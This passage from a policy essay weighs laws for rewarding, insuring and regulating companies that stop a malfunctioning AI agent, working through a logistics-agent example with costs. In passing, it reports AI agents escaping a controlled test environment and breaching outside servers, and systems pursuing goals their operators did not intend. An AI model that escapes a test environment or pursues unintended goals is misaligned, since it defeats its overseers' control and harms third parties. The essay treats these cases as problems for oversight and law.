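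The Secretary would also have to wait for an incident. Unintended damage counts as an incident only if it kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million, over twelve times the estimated loss here. The definition also covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. That might include the logistics agent, but a program that overwrites records by mistake may not have that as a goal.

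The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the breach began inside a test of a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion still applied.

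The bill also doesn't reward outsiders, give them immunity, or compensate a clinic that loses service. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends. If it doesn't, the bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of the House.

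Perez would let an agency give emergency orders to the companies that host agents, run models and pass agents' requests to other services. The agency could issue an order to prevent serious, imminent harm without waiting for an incident. Each order would have to identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, give reasons and set conditions for restarting. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still necessary, and anyone affected could get a prompt review. Companies that would have to help stop an agent would also need a plan before it went into use.

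This kind of order would apply to the host in the logistics case, and requiring it to name the activity precisely might have kept the clinic from losing service. But Perez's list of what an order should contain does not include payment for the company that carries it out, so lawmakers would still have to choose one of the schemes in the table.

Perez also expects some stops to fail. He would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running during an interruption, and would delay some irreversible actions, such as final settlement of a payment. Those measures would reduce the bill under any scheme. A clinic with a printed list of its appointments would probably lose much less than $90,000, and firms that could restore last Friday's records would lose much less than $8 million.

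### Private mistakes and public delays

Critics could accuse a company of vigilantism if it switches off systems it considers dangerous, and a reward gives the company a financial interest in finding danger. This criticism is weaker when a hosting company suspends its own customer under published terms than when a stranger enters someone else's server. A law could also limit private companies to pausing an agent and leave any lasting decision to an official.

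Competitors could abuse the power to stop an agent. A rival logistics company might send the host false complaints or forge a stop command. Perez warns that a system that obeys anyone who asks plausibly "can be commandeered as easily as halted". He would therefore require proof of each sender's identity and authority. These checks wouldn't catch a false complaint from a real company. Some large hosts also sell AI agents, so they may compete with the operator themselves. Lawmakers could deny payment and immunity to anyone who competes with the operator, unless an independent responder has confirmed the failure.

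Mistaken stops look like a small problem if only money is at stake, but they can also endanger people. Stopping the logistics agent costs $210,000, including the clinic's $90,000 loss, so in financial terms it is worthwhile if there is more than about a 3 percent chance that the agent is failing. But if the outage had hidden a patient's drug allergies from a doctor, $90,000 would badly understate the harm. The host often doesn't know what its customers use their servers for.

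Immunity laws and public orders also have limited reach when a stop crosses borders. If the host is in Ireland, the operator in Texas and the clinic in Korea, an Irish immunity law would not bind a Korean court. Similarly, a public agency can usually command only companies that its own courts can reach. Perez notes that a single agent may depend on firms in several countries, and none of the laws he surveyed requires those firms to cooperate in stopping it.

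Stopping an AI system hastily can also destroy evidence. H.R. 9917 would make the AI company preserve its records, but some of the most useful evidence may be on the host's servers. The host can usually copy a server's disks and memory before shutting it down. A law could make that copy a condition of payment, except when copying would take too long.

Public orders would reduce some of these risks, but they may come too late. If the $8 million loss builds up evenly over 80 hours, each hour of delay costs $100,000, and waiting a day for an order would cost $2.4 million. Waiting just over two hours would cost as much as the host's work and the clinic's loss combined.

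Governments can act quickly once officials decide to. Perez cites an Axios report that the US government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its Fable model in June 2026. But officials first have to learn that something is wrong, and H.R. 9917 would give companies 15 days to report an incident. During the Hugging Face intrusion, officials would not have known which company to order to stop the agents, because OpenAI had not yet recognized them as its own.

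The law could instead let the host act first and have an official review the decision. The host might pause the agent for up to 24 hours, notify an agency immediately, and restart the agent if the agency didn't extend the pause. The agency would need staff on duty at weekends, since otherwise a dangerous agent could restart because nobody had read the notice.

### When nobody owns the agent

Most of these schemes assume that the host can find the operator and that the operator can pay. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes several ways an agent can end up with no owner a court could hold responsible. The owner may be dead, missing or in a country beyond the court's reach. The agent may formally belong to a shell company with no money, or come from such a long chain of agents starting other agents that nobody can trace it to a person.

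Maritime law deals with missing owners by letting creditors seize and sell the ship. Pearson quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, as noting that this worked "even when the owner was insolvent, beyond the jurisdiction, or unknown". A host could similarly keep any unused credit in the agent's account. But many agents would have nothing worth seizing, and an agent cannot legally own assets.

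Rajagopalan would also treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a nationality, so any law-abiding company could refuse to serve it. This would make unregistered agents harder to run, but Pearson concedes that it would miss agents that use stolen credentials or private hardware.

Someone else would therefore have to pay. Under the combined scheme above, stopping the logistics agent would cost a fund $246,000 if the host received its full bonus. Stopping a hundred ownerless agents a year at that cost would take $24.6 million. The money could come from taxes, a levy on the AI industry or a pool of insurers.

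*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes industry funds modelled on those that repay depositors when a bank fails. AI companies would have to join and pay in advance, and those with riskier systems would pay more. The funds would compensate people who can't realistically win in court, for example because nobody could have foreseen the harm. Anyone who accepted a payment would give up the right to sue.

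The clinic and any of the forty firms that lost money before the stop would fit this plan well. But the plan is for victims, so lawmakers would have to extend it to rescuers. Funding it in advance would suit rescuers, because a host is more likely to spend $120,000 on a Friday night if the money to repay it already exists.

Deciding what to charge the levy on is hard. A 0.1 percent levy on $24.6 billion of AI sales would raise $24.6 million, but companies that give their models away would pay nothing, and anonymous operators may prefer those models. A levy on rented computing power would reach more of those operators, but it would also charge many businesses that have never run an agent.

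An insurance pool would make operators that buy insurance pay for those that don't. Britain's motor insurers already finance a bureau that compensates the victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. This works because drivers must have insurance. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends making insurance compulsory for some uses of AI. Until a legislature does that, operators could avoid contributing to a pool by not buying insurance.

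A tax-financed fund could start before such an insurance market exists. But it would charge taxpayers who had nothing to do with the agent, and it would give AI companies no reason to prevent the next failure. It makes more sense as a reserve for years when the levy falls short. Whichever fund pays should take over the claims of the host and the clinic, so it can bill the operator if one is found later. To guard against staged rescues, it should also reimburse costs before paying bonuses.

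### Fines, insurance and bounty hunters

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a system that would rely much more on markets. Everyone would have to carry insurance that could pay large fines for their crimes, and private bounty hunters would gather evidence and earn a bounty for each conviction. Supporters call this system fine-insured bounties. Hunters would be fully responsible for any harm they caused, so one who interrupted the clinic would owe it $90,000.

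In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail*, Hanson suggests setting each fine at the harm to society divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. If an agent did $8 million of harm and hunters caught four out of five offenders, the fine would be $10 million plus the cost of enforcement. An insurer facing such a fine would have good reason to insist on overnight monitoring. It would also be willing to pay a host $156,000 to stop the agent early, and nobody would need to calculate a reward.

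Hanson designed this system for crimes and left accidents to ordinary law, so it would not cover the logistics agent without changes. His proposal in *Foom Liability* ("foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway improvement in AI) comes closer to covering it. It combines strict liability with compulsory insurance for harms that could exceed the responsible party's wealth, and adds extra damages where some harms might go unpenalized.

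Other writers have applied the bounties to AI. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* describes a hypothetical $1,000 fine for working to advance AI, paid to whoever turns the offender in. The website Extinction Bounties also aims to deter runaway AI development by rewarding people who report it. Both would pay for reporting the people who build AI, rather than for stopping a system that is already running.

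A bounty for convictions is poorly suited to emergencies, because the hunter earns nothing until someone has broken the law. Hanson concedes that a hunter who saw a crime coming might wait for it to happen. Hunters could instead sell warnings to insurers, but that would make blackmail easier. If the fine were $10 million and the bounty $1 million, a hunter with evidence could offer to keep quiet for $5 million, and both the hunter and the insurer would gain.

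When the gap between fine and bounty is that large, Hanson would restrict contact between hunters and insurers and give up on hunters' help with prevention. That would be a mistake for AI agents, because the host may need to call the insurer while the agent is still running. Lawmakers could instead pay the bounty for a verified stop and base the fine on the harm already done. The system would still need a separate fund for ownerless agents, because nobody would have insured them.

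### Choices any scheme must settle

Whichever scheme lawmakers choose, they would have to settle at least seven matters. The last column gives one workable answer for the logistics case.

| Choice | Main options | A possible rule for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm that has happened, is under way or seems imminent | Act once records are changing without explanation at several firms |
| Contact with the operator | Before the stop, or as soon as possible | Try for fifteen minutes, at a cost of $25,000 in further losses, then stop the agent |
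| Permitted acts | Pausing, blocking access, shutting down, deleting | Pause the agent's servers and delete nothing |
| Logs | Who copies them, when, and who keeps them | Copy disks and memory first, and give a copy to a third party |
| Standard of care | Good faith, gross negligence or ordinary carelessness | Immunity short of gross negligence, with a smaller bonus for lesser mistakes |
| Payer | Operator, insurer, victims or a fund | The operator or its insurer, then a levy-financed fund |
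| Adjudicator | Court, agency or arbitrator | An arbitrator for the bill, an agency for any longer stop |

Some of these choices depend on one another. An operator that has to pay will challenge a weak claim, but a fund has less reason to, because it is spending other people's money. A scheme that relies on a fund should therefore have a stricter trigger, such as damage that shows up in the victims' own records. A scheme that permits more kinds of acts should likewise set a higher standard of care. Almost anyone could be allowed to pause a server, because the owner can restart it, but deleting a program should require the owner's consent or an official order.

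The duty to contact the operator also needs a rule for when the operator answers and refuses help. The host could give the operator half an hour to explain how it will stop the damage, a delay that would cost the forty firms about $50,000. If the explanation made sense, the host would have to not intervene. An operator that refused help and then let the agent carry on should have to pay for the further losses, even if no one proves it was negligent.

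An ordinary lawsuit over a $156,000 bill would be slow and expensive. An arbitrator with a published list of rates could settle it faster, and the award would be easier to enforce abroad, because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty on recognizing foreign arbitration awards. But arbitration normally requires both sides to agree to it. The operator and the clinic could agree to it in their hosting contracts. The forty firms have no contract with the host, and neither does a stranger who finds the agent first. A legislature would have to assign their claims to a court or an agency.
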